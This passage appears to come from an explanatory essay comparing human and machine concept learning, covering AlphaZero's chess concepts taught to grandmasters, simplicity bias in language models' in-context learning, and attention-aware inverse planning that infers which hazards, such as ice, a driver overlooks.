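AlphaZero is a cleaner case because it learned from the rules of chess without seeing any human games. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported that they could read many human chess concepts from its internal activity, such as whether a king is under threat. People and AlphaZero have very different limits, so this finding supports the shared-world argument, at least in a game with fixed rules and a clear goal. It shows that the network encodes the information, but not that the network uses it as a person would.

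In a 2025 study, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They searched for directions in the network's internal activity that distinguished one set of positions or lines of play from another. They kept a concept only if a second network could learn it from examples and if AlphaZero's games expressed it better than human games did.

Four top grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and solved new puzzles. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often on the new puzzles than on the first set. The sample was small, and some of the improvement could have come from practice with this type of puzzle.

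If the grandmasters learned the concepts, their memories must have been large enough to hold them, and what they had lacked was experience. That fits Griffiths's point about limited time better than it fits an explanation based on working memory. But the researchers had selected concepts that were easy to teach. AlphaZero may have others that no person could use at the board, and this experiment would have missed them.

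### A preference for simple rules

People usually learn a concept more easily when a short formula defines it, and limited memory is one possible reason. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) tested whether language models show the same pattern. They invented a word, "bnik", and gave models 20 examples such as "There are 10 apples. Alice has 3 of the apples", each labelled to show whether Alice had bnik of the apples. The models then had to label a new example.

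The complexity of a concept was the number of operations in its shortest formula. "Less than 5" needs one, while "between 5 and 10" needs three (two comparisons and an "and"). As complexity rose from one to five, average accuracy fell from 90 to 74 per cent for the largest model, Qwen2-72B, and from 83 to 66 per cent for Gemma 2-9B. The correlations between complexity and accuracy ranged from −0.85 to −0.96, but each was calculated from only five averages, and the one for the largest model was not quite statistically significant.

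These models date from 2024, and Wang and colleagues warn that newer ones may behave differently. A much stronger model might get nearly everything right at all five levels, and researchers would then need harder concepts to detect a preference.

All 20 examples stayed in the prompt, so the models did not have to remember them as a person would. This suggests that a preference for simple rules doesn't depend on human memory limits. The models could have acquired the preference from human text, where ideas like "less than half" are common. But Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Fausto Carcassi and Jakub Szymanik in which networks that learned logical concepts from scratch showed a similar preference, which can't have come from human text.

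In theory, a learner can favour short rules without any limit on memory, as the Rational Rules model of concept learning does. Limited memory could still make people's preference for simple rules stronger than a machine's. To test this, researchers would have to teach people and machines the same concepts from the same examples.

### Mistaking an oversight for a preference

Differences in what people and machines represent also matter when a machine infers what someone wants. Inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method, infers which rewards would explain a person's behaviour, assuming that the person knows the whole situation and acts more or less optimally. If a driver crosses a patch of ice without noticing it, this method may infer that the driver likes ice.

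*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, from October 2025, instead infers what a person tends to overlook. It starts from value-guided construal, in which people plan with only the objects worth representing, and adds a bias H for or against noticing particular kinds of object:

P(C) ∝ exp[VOR(C) + H(C)]

Here C is the set of objects the driver represents, and VOR is its value for planning after subtracting the number of objects. Someone who has mostly driven in southern California might have a bias against noticing ice. The probability of a route adds up all the sets that could have led to it:

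P(route) = Σ P(route | C) P(C)

The method searches for the biases that make the observed routes most probable. Suppose a driver is equally likely to notice or overlook the ice, and crosses it 10 per cent of the time after noticing it and 95 per cent of the time after overlooking it. If the driver crosses the ice once, the probability that they overlooked it rises from 50 to about 90 per cent.

A simulation of a car on a grid illustrates this. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, while hitting a traffic cone loses 10 and hitting a parked car loses 100. Ice has no penalty, but the car has a 40 per cent chance of slipping sideways on it. A driver who represents everything avoids both patches of ice. A driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice crosses one patch but avoids the other. With a strong bias, the driver crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

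In another scene, the simulated driver overlooked ice and crossed two patches about equally often. The researchers gave inverse reinforcement learning the true rewards but let it infer an additional bonus or penalty for driving on ice. The resulting model of the driver behaved more erratically, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and regularly crossed only one of the two patches. Adjusting the driver's preferences could not correct for the false assumption that the driver had seen everything.

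An assistant in the car should respond differently in each case. A driver who had overlooked the ice would want a warning, but one who liked ice would go out of the way to reach it and might welcome a route that crosses it.

Some biases are hard to infer because they rarely affect the route. A driver who tends to overlook parked cars, for example, will usually notice them anyway, because hitting one loses so many points. The researchers also tried the method on ten real traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company, and recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers fairly reliably from about 12 minutes of driving each. These simulated drivers attended to only one other vehicle at a time and behaved as the model assumes. Real drivers also change what they attend to during a trip, and the researchers have not tested the method on them yet.
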